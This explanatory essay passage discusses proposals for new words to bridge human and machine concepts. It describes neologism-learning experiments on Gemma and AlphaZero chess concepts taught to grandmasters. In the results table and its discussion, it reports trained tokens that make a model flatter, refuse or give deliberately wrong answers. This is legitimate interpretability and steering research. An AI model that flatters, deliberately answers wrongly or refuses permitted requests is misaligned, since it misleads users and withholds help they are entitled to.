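The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that communication between people and machines will generally require new words (neologisms). Some would be used to teach human concepts to machines, and others to teach machine concepts to people.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. For example, researchers once found a neuron whose activity was related to how positive a text was, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name makes it easy to assume that the neuron represents the human concept of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would use a new label, such as "sentiment_M", as a reminder that the neuron's concept probably differs from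 the human one in ways nobody has yet investigated.

They also expect useful words to settle at a suitable level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would rarely apply, while "thing" applies to almost everything, so it conveys little. Words can also combine, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", so a small vocabulary can express many ideas.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that long descriptions in existing words may be able to replace new words, but argue that such descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. This is a good reason to want new words, but it concerns convenience more than understanding. Someone who knows the phrase "blue square or red circle" learns nothing about S xor C from hearing a single word for it. The argument for new words is stronger for concepts that nobody can describe adequately at any reasonable length, which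 may include the chess concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues expect machine concepts to become less like human ones once machines surpass people, because the machines will then rely on knowledge that people don't have. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and is still not fully understood. If they are right, this answers another objection, that machine concepts will become more like human ones as models improve.

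A new word lets people refer to a concept while they are still finding out what it means. This does not imply that naming the concept explains it.

### Teaching a new word to a language model

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later tested a way to create such words. A language model represents each token by a vector called its embedding. The researchers added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model, and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single". They then trained the new token's embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged.

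Each training example contained a prompt and two responses. The prompt was a question followed by a request for an answer of the new kind. One response showed the intended behaviour and the other was ordinary. Training made the intended response more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary one. Each concept had 2,100 examples, based on 700 questions.

The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant, which they call self-verbalization. They asked for synonyms and gave it a 12-question questionnaire. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised the questionnaire answers in a longer description. To check a synonym or description, they put it in the request in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way.

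The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each version closed. For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2, so closing 98% of the gap brings the average down to about two sentences. A figure above 100% means the behaviour was stronger than in the training examples.

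| Intended behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for every behaviour except long answers. The descriptions worked almost as well on average, even though Gemma had never been trained to describe the words. The description for frequent use of "like" was much less effective, which shows that a model can respond to a word correctly without giving a usable description of it.

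Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, worked for no reason a person would recognise. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

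They also trained three words together, one each for answers that were short, contained more numbers, or were "likely", meaning that a Gemini model gave them a higher probability than a reference answer. When a request combined all three words, the harmonic mean of the success rates was 0.48, compared with 0.39 when the prompt contained five examples instead. For "likely" alone, the score was 0.67 with the word and 0.28 with examples. Examples worked better for "short" alone, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.74 for the word.

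"Likely" comes closest of these words to naming a machine concept, since people already have concepts of brevity, flattery and refusal. But the experiment measured whether Gemma could produce likely answers, and no people tried to learn what such answers have in common. The earlier position paper included one word for a machine's own standard, "good_M", trained on responses that a Gemma model had rated highly. Requests for "extremely good_M" responses produced an average self-rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". The researchers read the responses and noticed that the good ones were effusive and that a bad one was a refusal. This is a modest example of people learning about a machine's concept from a new word.

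Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly extended what models can learn. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) uses new words for skills, while *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) trains new words on written definitions. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) also trains a model to produce the new word and to recognise whether an answer shows the behaviour the word stands for.

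### Do teacher and pupil mean the same thing?

A pupil whose scores improve after teaching has probably learned something, but it may not be the teacher's concept. Suppose a chess puzzle has three plausible moves and the most natural one is wrong. A player who has learned only to distrust natural moves will reject it, guess between the other two, and be right half the time. The grandmasters were right 47% of the time after studying, so we can't tell from their scores whether they had learned anything more specific.

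Schut and colleagues describe two puzzles that belong to the same concept. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where Black could attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the position of Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. In the other puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

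Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, but they admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. They also looked for related concepts that already have names, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. This gives some idea of the subject but doesn't define the concept, and without a definition the researchers can't check whether the grandmaster's idea is the same as AlphaZero's.

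The language-model experiments have a similar problem. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word it was supposed to explain. But its instructions were to give random words or strings of characters, avoid complete sentences and perhaps refuse to engage. Such answers are wrong, but so is a fluent answer with a false date, which a reader of the description would not expect. A description can therefore produce the measured behaviour and still mislead readers about the concept.

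Proponents can reply that exact agreement is the wrong standard. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and test whether someone has it by whether it helps them solve new problems. Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words but say that these don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful. For example, if "good_M" answers match a person's idea of a good answer except that they are too long, the person can ask for a short "good_M" answer and check the result.

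This standard is sensible for controlling a model but too weak for explanation. "Lack" is a useful instruction by this standard, but a reader who saw it as the name of a concept would not guess that it meant brevity. An explanation also has to work when the reader can't check the result.

A stricter test would require the pupil to recognise the concept as well as use it. After studying the puzzles, the grandmasters could have sorted new positions by concept, including positions that looked similar but did not fit. Comparing their choices with the direction v would show where their understanding of the concept differed from what v represents. This would resemble the prediction tests used for written descriptions, but with predictions made by a person who had studied the concept. Giving some players the same amount of practice on other concepts would help to separate learning of this concept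 from gains in general skill.

### When nobody has a name for the concept

If people can acquire grounding, a concept that nobody can name may still meet the requirement once someone learns it. Whether it is grounded then depends on who is learning, how they are taught and how much time they have. Most people could learn S xor C in about a minute. The chess concepts are far harder, since world champions still missed more than half of the new puzzles after studying four examples of each concept.

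Some limit on learning is necessary, however, because with enough time a person could memorise almost any rule that applies to a small number of cases. The requirement could instead be based on how many examples a particular person needs before they can apply the concept correctly to new cases. We could measure that number, but somebody would still have to decide how many examples are acceptable and which new cases to include.

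It would also be hard to tell why a lesson failed. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters a fixed amount of time and suggest that they might have learned more by playing out their own moves against AlphaZero. The five concepts on which scores did not rise may be beyond human players, or may only need more practice or a better lesson. The teachability filter doesn't show which explanation is right, because its student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, and what such a network learns easily may be hard for a person.
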